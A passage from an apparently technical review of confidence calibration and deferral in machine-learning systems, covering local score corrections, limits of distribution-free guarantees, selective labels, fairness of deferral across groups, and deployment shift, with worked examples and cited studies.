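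The correction still lowers the total cost in this example, from 225 to 210. It would raise the total only if type C made up more than about one case in eight. An organisation that looks only at total cost might therefore be satisfied, even though the cost for type C has more than doubled. If the cases are patients, type C patients are harmed while the others benefit.

The outcome also depends on which cases type C falls among. If it fell among type B cases, its score would drop to 0.55, and the system would still defer it. The new score would be closer to the true accuracy of 0.40, but only by luck.

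### Why a good test result can mislead

The argument that local correction can create false reliability has four premises:

1. A team trusts the correction because it reduced error on held-out cases.
2. The held-out cases came from the same labelled pool as the cases used to build the correction.
3. The correction also changes scores for inputs outside that pool.
4. Nothing in a changed score shows that it lacks support there.

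If all four hold, the team will trust some scores that no relevant labelled case supports.

Lower held-out error is a good reason to trust the correction on similar cases. People seem likely to extend that trust too far, because participants in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues followed confidence labels even when the labels led them to wrong answers. Whether they do so here would have to be tested.

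The second premise holds for the 2026 experiments because their splits are random. A random split is less of a problem if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases in use. If none of 1,000 such cases were type C, we could then be 95% confident that type C makes up less than about 0.3% of use. A type C as common as the one in the example can be missing only if the labelled cases come from somewhere else or have been filtered. Exam questions, for instance, are not a random sample of what people ask a chatbot.

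A team can also make the test harder by leaving one exam subject out of training and validation, then measuring whether the correction helps or hurts on that subject. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report no such test, although several of their datasets record the subject of each question.

Like local methods, isotonic regression and temperature scaling change the scores of inputs outside the labelled pool. But local correction can also reorder cases, which helps with types A and B and can do harm here. Type C's score started below type B's (0.70 against 0.80) and ended above it (0.85 against 0.65), although the model is much less accurate on type C.

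The method already computes the neighbourhood mass, so a system could display it with the score as a warning, or act on it. This would flag an input far from all the labels, at least with a narrow bandwidth, but it would miss type C among the type A cases, where the mass is high.

A sceptic could reply that the raw score for type C has no support either. That is true. No labelled case supported the confidence of 0.70, which was already 0.30 too high, so the correction did not create the lack of evidence. Its effect on the score can still be harmful. If the true calibration error is $\delta$ and the correction adds $\hat\delta$, the expected Brier score changes by

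$$\hat\delta^2 - 2\,\delta\,\hat\delta$$

If the corrections on unlabelled types are unrelated to the true errors there, the second term averages to zero and only the first remains. Corrections of ±0.15 then worsen the Brier score by 0.0225 on average. For type C, where the correction has the wrong sign, the score worsens by 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125.

Some unsupported corrections will help. For example, if an unlabelled type with a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.40 fell among type B cases, its score would drop to 0.65 and the system would defer it. If models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, unsupported corrections will usually help when they lower the score and hurt when they raise it.

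The correction also gives people a new reason to trust the score. Users may know that a raw confidence score is rough, but a corrected score is presented as reflecting the model's record on similar inputs, which is false for type C.

### What anyone can guarantee for a single input

A guarantee that held at every input would solve the problem, but nobody can give a useful one without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates a result that Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. Suppose a method predicts a range for a numerical outcome, such as a change in blood pressure, and the range must contain the outcome with a fixed probability at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then the range's expected length is infinite at almost every input, except for inputs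 common enough to occur repeatedly. This is because the labelled cases almost never include the exact input in question, and without further assumptions the outcome there could be anything.

Barber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee is nearly as hard to achieve. It requires the range to contain the outcome 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude solution is to use ranges so wide that they miss only 0.5% of outcomes overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group with 10% of the cases, that group's miss rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size.

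*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies confidence intervals for $\eta(x)$, the true probability that an answer is right, which is the quantity that matters for confidence scores. The requirement is even weaker here, since the intervals only have to be valid on average over new inputs. Yet if a model is right with probability 0.8 on every input, any 90% confidence interval with this guarantee must have an average length of at least 0.75, however many labels are available.

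This is because two different situations produce the same labels. In one, the model has an 80% chance of being right on each input. In the other, it is certain to be right on 80% of inputs and certain to be wrong on the rest, with the two kinds finely mixed. If no input ever occurs twice, no amount of data can distinguish these situations, so an interval that is valid in both must be wide.

Repeated inputs make the task easier. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that intervals can shrink towards zero only if the number of distinct inputs is small relative to the square of the number of labelled cases. The square makes sense because $n$ cases spread evenly over $M$ inputs contain about $n^2/(2M)$ pairs with the same input. A form with ten yes-or-no fields has only 1,024 possible inputs, so 20,000 labelled cases would include many repeats, whereas free-text questions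 rarely repeat.

Local estimates can still be accurate. Averaging over neighbours works if accuracy changes gradually from one input to the next, but it can take a great many labels. Barber gives the standard rate. With $n$ labels, $d$ input dimensions and a known limit on how fast $\eta$ can change, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as many labels. A learned map can reduce the number of dimensions that matter, but then the result depends on the map being right.

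### Weaker guarantees that are possible

Limiting the groups in advance makes useful guarantees possible. A hospital could define a few age bands and apply conformal prediction separately within each, but every band would need enough labelled cases of its own.

The guarantee gets harder to achieve as the family of groups gets richer. Barber and colleagues measure this richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. They prove that with $n$ labelled cases, once the VC dimension reaches $2n + 2$, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is no easier to achieve than covering every possible group. The family of all balls in $d$ dimensions has VC dimension $d + 1$, so for balls and inputs described by 4,096 numbers, the result applies with up to 2,047 labelled cases.

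Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, study methods that treat a thin neighbourhood very differently from the kernel estimate. The basic method gives more weight to nearby labelled cases but reserves a share for the new case, whose error could be arbitrarily large. With a Gaussian kernel that share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + m(x)}$$

A range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time is finite only when the reserved share is at most 10%, which requires a mass of at least 9. With a mass of 0.002, the share is 99.8% and the range is infinite. An infinite range is useless as a prediction, but it makes clear that there is too little evidence.

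This basic method can miss its 90% target even on average over all inputs. Hore and Barber fix this by centring the weights on a random point near the input. The average guarantee then holds exactly. Approximate guarantees also hold for suitable neighbourhoods, such as a five-year age band instead of one exact age, and under limited changes in the distribution of inputs.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead control an average of the miss rates across many neighbourhoods. Their main version uses the root mean square, which gives more weight to high miss rates than an ordinary average does. The guarantee is exact for any sample size and any distribution, but some neighbourhoods can still have high miss rates. For example, a root mean square of 0.1 allows a miss rate above 0.2 in up to a quarter of them.

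Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, divide the error of such methods at a given input into three parts: error from estimating the score, from having a limited number of labelled cases, and from a mismatch between that input and the cases used to set the threshold. For type C among type A cases, the mismatch is the main problem, and more type A labels would not reduce it.

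### Two worlds with the same records

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a short proof that past records alone cannot establish how risky current automated decisions are. The setting is a bank that approves some payments automatically, blocks others and sends the rest to analysts. The bank often learns whether a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when a customer disputes it. The proof, applied here to approvals, runs as follows:

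1. Take any rule that uses the records so far to approve some current payments automatically.
2. Imagine one world in which all those payments are genuine and another in which they are all fraudulent, with everything else the same.
3. The outcomes of those payments have not arrived yet, so the records are identical in both worlds and the rule approves the same payments.
4. The error rate among them is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so no promised limit below 100% holds in both.

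The labelled cases of types A and B fit both a model that is always right on type C and one that is always wrong on it. The corrected score is 0.85 either way.

The proof shows that a guarantee needs some assumption linking past outcomes to current ones, even though its scenario, in which every approved payment is fraudulent, is far-fetched. Deng assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can rise and combines this with random checks of past payments. Payments without enough evidence stay with the analysts.

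The share of decisions that can be automated depends heavily on the assumed limit on how fast the error rate can rise. In a simulation on online payments, a bank that wanted at most 2% fraud among automatic approvals could automate 84.4% of decisions if it assumed a constant error rate, but only 5.4% if it allowed for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day. Changes in the model's scores can't show which assumption is right, so whoever sets the limit has to justify it on other grounds.

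### When decisions determine which labels exist

Decisions based on a score can also shrink the score's labelled coverage. In many systems, the correct answer becomes known only if a person handles the case. Once a local correction leads the system to accept type A cases and defer type B cases, new labels come only from type B, and the evidence about type A gets older.

Suppose type A then changes, and the model's accuracy on it falls from 95% to 50%. The old labels still support high confidence, so the system keeps accepting type A, and no new label reveals the change.

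Discarding old labels creates a different problem. As the type A labels disappear, the mass around type A falls towards zero, but the weights still add up to 1, so the estimate for type A eventually comes from type B labels. This lowers the confidence for type A from 0.95 to 0.65. The system then starts deferring type A, which is wasteful but at least produces new labels.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that receives the correct answer only when it abstains. The basic algorithm starts with a finite set of candidate rules and drops any rule it observes making a mistake. If the remaining rules agree on a case, it follows them. Otherwise, it abstains with a small probability $p$ to obtain the correct answer, and gives one of the suggested answers the rest of the time.

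A higher $p$ means more unnecessary abstentions but fewer mistakes. Over a million cases, a $p$ of 1% adds at most about 10,000 abstentions compared with the best rule that never makes a mistake. A $p$ of 0.1% lowers that limit to about 1,000 but makes the upper limit on mistakes ten times as high. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off as the number of cases grows.

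By the same arithmetic, random deferral would expose type C slowly. If the system defers a random 1% of the cases it would otherwise accept, it lets about 99 errors through for each one it finds. That may be tolerable for product recommendations, but it is hard to justify for diagnoses.

In other settings, the labels are missing on the opposite side. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, because they were in jail. The "appeared" label on the rest doesn't show whether they would have returned if released.

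Steging and Zbiegień trained models with five ways of handling the missing outcomes. Two of these closely match the two worlds in Deng's proof. One assumes that nearly all detained defendants would have appeared, and the other assumes that none would have. They then tested the models on defendants with known outcomes, using an accuracy measure that runs from −100 to 100. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the models trained under these two assumptions scored 10.61 and 10.56.

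A test on known outcomes therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either of these XGBoost models. The choice of assumption still changed the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. The random forest scores were further apart, at 11.37 and 9.79. But even a clear difference in scores among released defendants wouldn't show how detained ones would have behaved.

Another of the five methods fills in each missing outcome from the 52 most similar cases with known outcomes. This resembles giving type C the correction that belongs to type A. The method works only if defendants with similar recorded data behave similarly after release. A judge may have detained someone because of a threat or a travel plan that the data don't include, in which case the most similar released defendants are a poor guide to how that person would have behaved. Steging and Zbiegień note that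 all five methods rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

### Safeguards built into the score

A system can build some protection into the corrected score. The table below applies several rules to type C, again with a raw confidence of 0.70, a local estimate of +0.15 and a threshold of 0.75. In one column, type C lies far from all labels and has a mass of 2, and in the other it lies among type A cases and has a mass of 400.

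| Rule | Far from all labels | Among type A cases |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.85, accept | 0.85, accept |
| No correction if the mass is below 45 | 0.70, defer | 0.85, accept |
| Lower bound from the variance formula | 0.14, defer | 0.80, accept |
| No increases at all | 0.70, defer | 0.70, defer |

A minimum mass is the simplest safeguard. A gentler version adds a constant $m_0$ to the denominator of the estimate:

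$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(x, x_i)\, r_i}{m(x) + m_0}$$

The weights then add to less than 1, and the correction shrinks toward zero as the mass falls. With $m_0 = 20$, the estimate in the three-question example goes from −0.50 to about −0.045. Both versions fall back on the raw score, which has no local support either. Where errors are much worse than deferrals, it is safer to defer every low-mass case, whatever its score.

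Neither version detects type C cases that the learned map places among type A cases, because both measure the mass on that map. A team could also measure the mass using the language model's original hidden states, which group questions by subject more clearly, so a new subject might stand out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test this, and an unfamiliar input could resemble labelled ones in the hidden states too.

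Wider intervals and their lower bounds have the same weakness, and collecting more type A labels makes it worse. As the mass grows from 400 to 10,000, the lower bound on type C's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, while the true accuracy remains 0.40.

A more cautious rule would always let the correction lower a confidence score, but let it raise one only when there are enough labels. If a team uses neighbourhood mass to judge whether there are enough, the correction will still raise the confidence of type C cases that sit among type A cases. The team could instead count labelled cases that share a recorded category with the new case, such as the same exam subject or hospital. This helps only if some recorded category separates type C from type A.

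The strictest version never raises a confidence. In the example, type A stays at 0.80 and the system still accepts it, type B falls to 0.65, and type C stays at 0.70. The total cost is 175, the lowest in the earlier table. The rule is more costly when the threshold is higher. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.90, the system would defer type A as well, at an average cost of 0.10 per case instead of 0.075.

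Never raising a score also makes the scores too low on average. Types A and B together would have an average confidence of 0.725 and an accuracy of 0.80. Noise lowers the scores further, because the rule keeps chance reductions and discards chance increases. With a mass of 20 and no true error, the average reduction could be about 0.045. The corrected scores are better suited to deciding which cases to defer than to telling a user how likely an answer is to be right.

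None of the studies discussed here tested such a rule. Such a rule also can't help with an unlabelled type whose raw score is already above the threshold. If the model had given type C a confidence of 0.80, the system would accept those cases with or without the correction, and only outcomes from type C could reveal the mistake.

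## Underrepresented groups

Type C had no labelled cases. Many real groups have a few, enough to compute a local estimate but not to make it accurate. Such a group may be demographic, like women over 80, or any other uncommon kind of case, like patients with a rare disease. Its estimate can be wrong because there are too few labels to measure the model's error, because the method averages the group with cases unlike it, or because the labels themselves are less accurate for that group. A team needs to know which problem it has, because adding labels fixes a shortage but doesn't correct wrong labels.

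### Too few labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar average residuals over a reference bank of at most 20,000 labelled cases, which they draw uniformly from the training data. A group that forms 0.1% of the data therefore has about 20 cases in the bank. Estimating an accuracy $a$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{e^2}$$

cases. For an accuracy near 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, that is $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 \approx 246$. With 20 cases the margin is about 0.18, which is larger than the errors of 0.15 in types A and B.

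A perfect record on a small sample is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If the model makes no errors on 20 cases, its true error rate could still be nearly 14%, because a model that is right 86% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. By the same standard, a team would need 149 cases without a mistake to show that the error rate is below 2%.

Uniform sampling makes the shortage worse than necessary. MedMCQA, the largest of the four datasets, has about 193,000 questions, 80% of which are used for training. A group with 0.1% of the questions would have about 154 training cases, but the bank would keep only about 20. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose uniform sampling because it preserves the training distribution and limits computation. Keeping all 154 would add almost no computation, although each would need a smaller weight wherever the group's cases are mixed with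 others.

### Averaging a group with unlike cases

The penalty for low neighbourhood mass can also hide small groups. Each case adds at most 1 to the mass, so a group can reach the target of 20 on its own only if it has at least 20 cases in a training batch of 1,024, or about 2% of the data. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data has about one case per batch. The penalty therefore pushes the network to place that group near other cases, whether or not the model makes similar errors on both.

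Suppose a small group has 20 cases in the bank, with a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of only 0.50, and the network places them among 380 type A cases. If all 400 get equal weight, the estimate for a new member of the group is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{20(-0.30) + 380(0.15)}{400} \approx +0.13$$

Adding this to the confidence raises it to 0.93, although the model is right only half the time. The mass of 400 makes the estimate look precise. Unlike type C, this group had labels, but the type A residuals outweighed them.

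The mistake will barely affect an overall score. If the group forms 0.1% of all cases, correcting its confidence perfectly would lower the overall Brier score by $0.001 \times 0.30^2 = 0.00009$. The method chooses its settings by the Brier score on validation data, so errors in such a small group have almost no effect on which settings it chooses.

### Labels that are less accurate for one group

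Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients from a group whose illnesses doctors often miss. It gives each diagnosis a confidence of 0.95 and gets 100 wrong. For 50 of those 100, the recorded diagnosis contains the same mistake, so the model appears to be right. Its measured accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence, but its true accuracy is 90%. With 100,000 patients and the same rate of recording errors, the measured accuracy would still be 95%.

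Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. For example, a lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that accepted applicants from two groups can look equally qualified even if the groups differ among all applicants. Predicting the missing outcomes makes it possible to compare everyone, but prediction errors then distort the measured gap between groups.

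### Why a stricter threshold can fail a group

If a model is less accurate for some group, raising the confidence threshold seems a natural precaution. It helps only if the group's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analysed this with the margin of an answer, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For a question with two options, they measured confidence as

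$$c = \tfrac12 \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for its chosen answer. A probability of 50% gives 0, and one of 88% gives 1. A threshold $\tau$ keeps right answers with a margin of at least $\tau$ and wrong answers with a margin of $-\tau$ or lower, so the accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Raising $\tau$ excludes the answers with margins near zero but keeps the confident errors. The following figures assume each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

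| Average margin | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Acceptance rate at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The last group gets worse because most of its confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margins of this general shape, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

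Jones and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets in which earlier work had found models relying on misleading cues. For instance, a network meant to detect fluid around the lungs may learn to recognise the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed. The researchers formed a group for each combination of correct answer and cue, and followed the group with the lowest initial accuracy.

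| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Tube or other support device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
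| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, accepting only the most confident half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues judged whether a threshold favours some groups by comparing it with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference keeps as many right and wrong answers as the model does, but picks them at random from all the model's right answers and all its wrong ones. If the top two groups in the bell-curve table are equally large, a threshold of 1 keeps 53% of their combined right answers and 19% of their combined wrong ones. Keeping those shares in each group would give the second group 86% accuracy, but it actually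 gets 82%. On the real datasets too, the worst group did substantially worse than under the reference.

Matching the reference is hard when the groups' initial accuracies differ widely. Jones and colleagues prove that, for groups with accuracies above 50%, the less accurate group can match the reference only if enough of its answers have margins near zero. For types A and B, with error rates of 5% and 35%, margins near zero would have to be at least seven times as common in type B as in type A.

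To reduce the accuracy gap between groups before setting any threshold, Jones and colleagues retrained the models with group DRO, which minimises the average training loss of whichever group has the highest. The groups' accuracies became much more similar, and the worst group then improved with stricter thresholds at about the reference's rate, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training cases but not for new ones. These experiments used image and text networks from 2020 or earlier on datasets with known problems, so they show that thresholds can widen gaps but not how often this happens.

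### Rare conditions and unfamiliar clinics in recent studies

Newer medical models have similar trouble with uncommon conditions. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. MedFuse, which combines health records with chest X-rays, had an average expected calibration error of 2.1%, but the error was 49.2% for patients who had the condition being predicted and 8.9% for those who did not. They attribute the difference to overconfidence on underrepresented conditions.

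Much of that difference would appear even with perfect calibration. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition and a model answers "no" for everyone with a confidence of 0.93. It is right 93% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But it is always wrong for patients with the condition and always right for the others, so its calibration error is 93% in the first group and 7% in the second. One of the 25 conditions comes close to this. Using health records alone, a model had errors of 91.6% and 6.9%, with an overall ECE of 0.6%. A doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't separate the two groups, and recalibration can't either. The high errors still matter in practice, because patients with rare conditions often get a confident "no" that a threshold would accept.

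Lechuga López and colleagues also tested deferring the system's most uncertain predictions. With every prediction included, MedFuse gave a patient with a condition a higher probability than a patient without it 73.9% of the time. Averaged over a range of deferral thresholds, the figure fell to 70.5%, although deferral should have raised it. Few patients with a condition remain at strict thresholds, so those values are noisy. The figure did rise steadily for three conditions with low calibration error for both groups of patients.

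Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average under deferral from 70.5% to 76.4%, but also raised the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.1% to 4.9%. The gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. Temperature scaling did not change the 70.5% average.

A good average can also hide a failing category in skin diagnosis. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested methods that output a set of possible diagnoses. With one model, a method that adapts to similar images included the true diagnosis 96.4% of the time overall, but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a skin lesion caused by sun damage. The failing diagnosis depended on the model and the image source, and wasn't always rare in the labelled data.

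Akhtar and Tanveer therefore look for failing diagnoses in validation data, then use separate labelled cases to set a looser inclusion rule for each. Diagnoses with too few validation cases automatically get a looser rule too. The rate for actinic keratosis rose to 97.0%. The method kept the rate above 95% for every diagnosis in all eight tests, which covered four models and two outside image collections. A competing method that protects diagnoses according to their frequency in the labelled data did so in one of the eight.

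The sets became almost useless in the process because they listed nearly every possible diagnosis, averaging 6.71 of seven on the first collection and 4.99 of five on the second. Sets this large will contain the correct diagnosis, but the doctor still has to work out which one it is. The system also deferred 13% of cases on the first collection and 32% on the second.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, a study of childhood epilepsy in Uganda. General-purpose language models often recommended drugs according to Western habits, which didn't fit local practice. The researchers had a model write and revise its own instructions after comparing its recommendations with local prescriptions for 50 patients. They used another 20 patients to help weight the versions of the instructions, then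 used agreement between the versions as the confidence estimate.

| | Same group of patients | Separate group of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the doctor, all visits | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The learning used no data from the patients in the second column, so their results show that a small amount of local data can make both the recommendations and the deferral score much more useful. Fifty patients were enough to reveal recurring mistakes, but checking that the confidence estimates were reliable took several hundred more.

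A prediction that matches the doctor's prescription isn't necessarily good treatment. Rajesh and colleagues warn that prescriptions also reflect which drugs a clinic has and which ones families can afford, so the model may learn local shortages along with local expertise. They chose the confidence thresholds after seeing the results, whereas a clinic would have to set them in advance. The figures also combine patients on one drug with patients on several, and the model was much worse at predicting combinations, so the confident half may consist mainly of the easier single-drug cases.

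### How deferral can move bias to people

Deferring more cases from a group protects its members only if people decide those cases well, and deferral can make this harder by changing the mix of cases people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied how deferral changes this mix and how the mix affects people's decisions. They grouped cases by correct answer rather than by demographic group.

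The researchers first trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with only 3.21% of the training images belonging to the rarer class. With a target of deferring 10% of all images, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer ones. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would make up at most about 16% of the images deferred to a doctor, since $0.0321 \times 0.483 / 0.10 \approx 0.155$. One class made up about 90% of the deferred cases only in other tasks, where the researchers had removed most of that class from the training data.

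In the second step, 226 people each classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. The model had deferred all of these images. Some participants saw equal numbers of each class, while others saw sets with 90% from one class. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with the unbalanced ones.

Participants did worst on the class they saw most. They recognised 62% of smooth galaxies when they made up 90% of the set, 72% when the set was balanced, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. In the mostly smooth set, participants called only about 57% of the images smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a more even mix and change their answers after a long run of identical ones. Participants in the unbalanced groups wrongly switched answers more often after longer runs, but this analysis was exploratory.

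Professionals may err in the opposite direction. The participants here were volunteers without expertise or feedback, and earlier research on airport security and mammography found that people miss targets more often, not less, when the targets are rare. Both patterns contradict the assumption that a person's accuracy on a case is independent of the other cases in the queue. If a lender's system defers mostly creditworthy applicants from one group, reviewers who expect half of them to default could refuse too many.

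Deferring cases to human reviewers delays decisions even when the reviewers are accurate. Suppose automatic loan decisions are immediate and manual ones take five days. If the system defers 10% of applications from one group and 40% from another, their average waits are half a day and two days. Closer scrutiny can also lead to more rejections in the group deferred more often. If reviewers refuse 5% of the files they open because of a missing document that the automatic process ignores, they turn down an extra 0.5% of applications from the first group and 2% from the second, even if both groups' paperwork is equally good.

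Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that a rule for deferring uncertain cases could amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. The rule appears neutral, but it may put a protected group at a particular disadvantage through slower and less consistent decisions. The organisation would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to reduce errors. That would be harder to show given the lending evidence they cite, in which most loan officers' overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured groups already better off.

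They prefer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, which keeps every applicant in the same process. Their argument is legal and uses hypothetical cases, and they accept that the effect on decisions is uncertain because reviewers may follow a wrong prediction despite the warning. They note that in criminal sentencing, a decision by a judge without a model is the normal safeguard, so more deferral isn't automatically a disadvantage. Deferral can also produce more labels for the group.

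Unequal deferral can be unintended or deliberate. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined predictions of how pupils would answer questions, with 20% of predictions deferred. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but it rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, which the authors attribute to harder cases. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. Deferral rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. An audit would also need each group's accuracy, waiting times and final decisions, but *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that fairness benchmarks in medical imaging omit deferral.

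### Remedies and the information they need

An organisation can set a separate confidence threshold for each group if it knows which group a new case belongs to. If confidence is 0.15 too high throughout a group and the intended threshold is 0.75, the group's threshold on the uncorrected score should be 0.90. With only 20 labels, that adjustment would be mostly guesswork. For a group like the worst one in CelebA, a higher threshold would reduce accuracy, so it would be better to defer the whole group or retrain the model. A threshold that uses sex or ethnicity directly would also need legal review, although Sargeant and colleagues list group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives to ordinary deferral.

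Many of the groups in these studies are defined partly by the correct diagnosis, such as "patients with fluid but no tube". Nobody can apply a threshold to such a group without already knowing the diagnosis. Akhtar and Tanveer's method avoids this problem by testing every possible diagnosis against its own rule, which also makes the method's sets so large.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every specified group, so someone must specify the groups or a family of rules that generates them. It has an advantage over fitting a separate correction to each group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that separate corrections fail once groups overlap or become too numerous to list.

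A small group can be on the list and still get almost no protection. In the definition given earlier, the limit on a group's squared calibration error is $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of cases. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group with 10% of cases has a limit of 0.01, which allows a typical error of 0.1. A group with 0.1% of cases has a limit of 1, which the squared error can never exceed. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also warns that its own error measure can be small for a small group even when that group's confidence is badly wrong.

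Tightening the limit on error takes many labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) also weights each group's error by its size, and the minimum number of labels needed grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error. Holding a group one tenth as large to the same standard within the group means dividing the permitted error by ten, which takes 1,000 times as many labels. This applies to a worst-case guarantee for a whole family of groups, and checking one named group takes far fewer labels.

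*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that deferral based on confidence falls disproportionately on small groups, and instead uses consistency with the broader groups that contain them to decide their cases. A simple version of this idea adds the broader group's record to the small group's own. If the model got 12 of 20 cases right in the small group, and the broader group's accuracy of 80% counts as 40 extra cases, the estimated accuracy is $(12 + 32)/60 \approx 73\%$. This estimate is less noisy than the small group's own 60%, but it is 13 points too high if the group's true accuracy is 60%. A person can inspect the choice of broader group more easily than a learned map.

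**Targeted labelling** is the most direct remedy when a group has too few labelled cases. If the group makes up 0.1% of cases, a team labelling at random would need about 246,000 labels to include 246 of its members. A team that can identify members in advance needs only 246 labels, but this requires a recorded attribute or some other way of finding the group. Targeted labelling doesn't help if the new labels repeat the old mistakes.

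An automatic search for regions with unusual errors doesn't require naming a group in advance, so it can find problems that nobody thought to look for. In tests on medical images, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. Sorting the same images by recorded attributes revealed no such failures. A follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), reports that discovered groups can also help reduce the gaps they reveal.

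Discovery is least reliable for small groups. Suppose a search examines 1,000 groups of 20 cases, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. About 87 groups will still score 65% or less by chance. A search strict enough to exclude those will also exclude many real failures of the same size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's penalty has a similar effect, because it discourages the network from separating groups below about 2% of the data.

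Discovered groups may also be hard to act on. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cautions that they can be clinically opaque and proposes tying them to features a person can interpret. In the 2025 study, groups of skin images matched visible features such as lesion size and colour, but groups of chest X-rays didn't correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. A hospital could therefore repair every region a search finds and still not know how well its system works for women or for an ethnic minority. To find out, it would have to record patients' sex and ethnicity and check each group directly.

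## Changes between the labelled data and the place of use

Even a hospital that has checked every group of patients has done so on past cases. Deployment shift is any difference between the cases or conditions during use and those that supplied the labels. Some kinds of shift don't affect a local estimate, but others make it badly wrong.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $D$ be the correct answer for an input $X$, such as whether a patient has a disease. ($Y$ still records whether the model's answer is right.)

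The mix of inputs can change while similar patients keep the same chance of disease:

$$P_{\text{new}}(X) \ne P_{\text{old}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(D \mid X) = P_{\text{old}}(D \mid X)$$

Patients at the place of use can differ from those in the labelled data, for example when a hospital starts to receive older patients. New equipment can cause a more extreme change. Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centres with three types of scanner. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses it to train a model on images from one type of scanner and test it on images from the other two. The scanner changes how the images look but doesn't affect whether the tissue contains cancer.

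The outcome can also become more or less common while each disease looks the same as before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(D) \ne P_{\text{old}}(D), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(X \mid D) = P_{\text{old}}(X \mid D)$$

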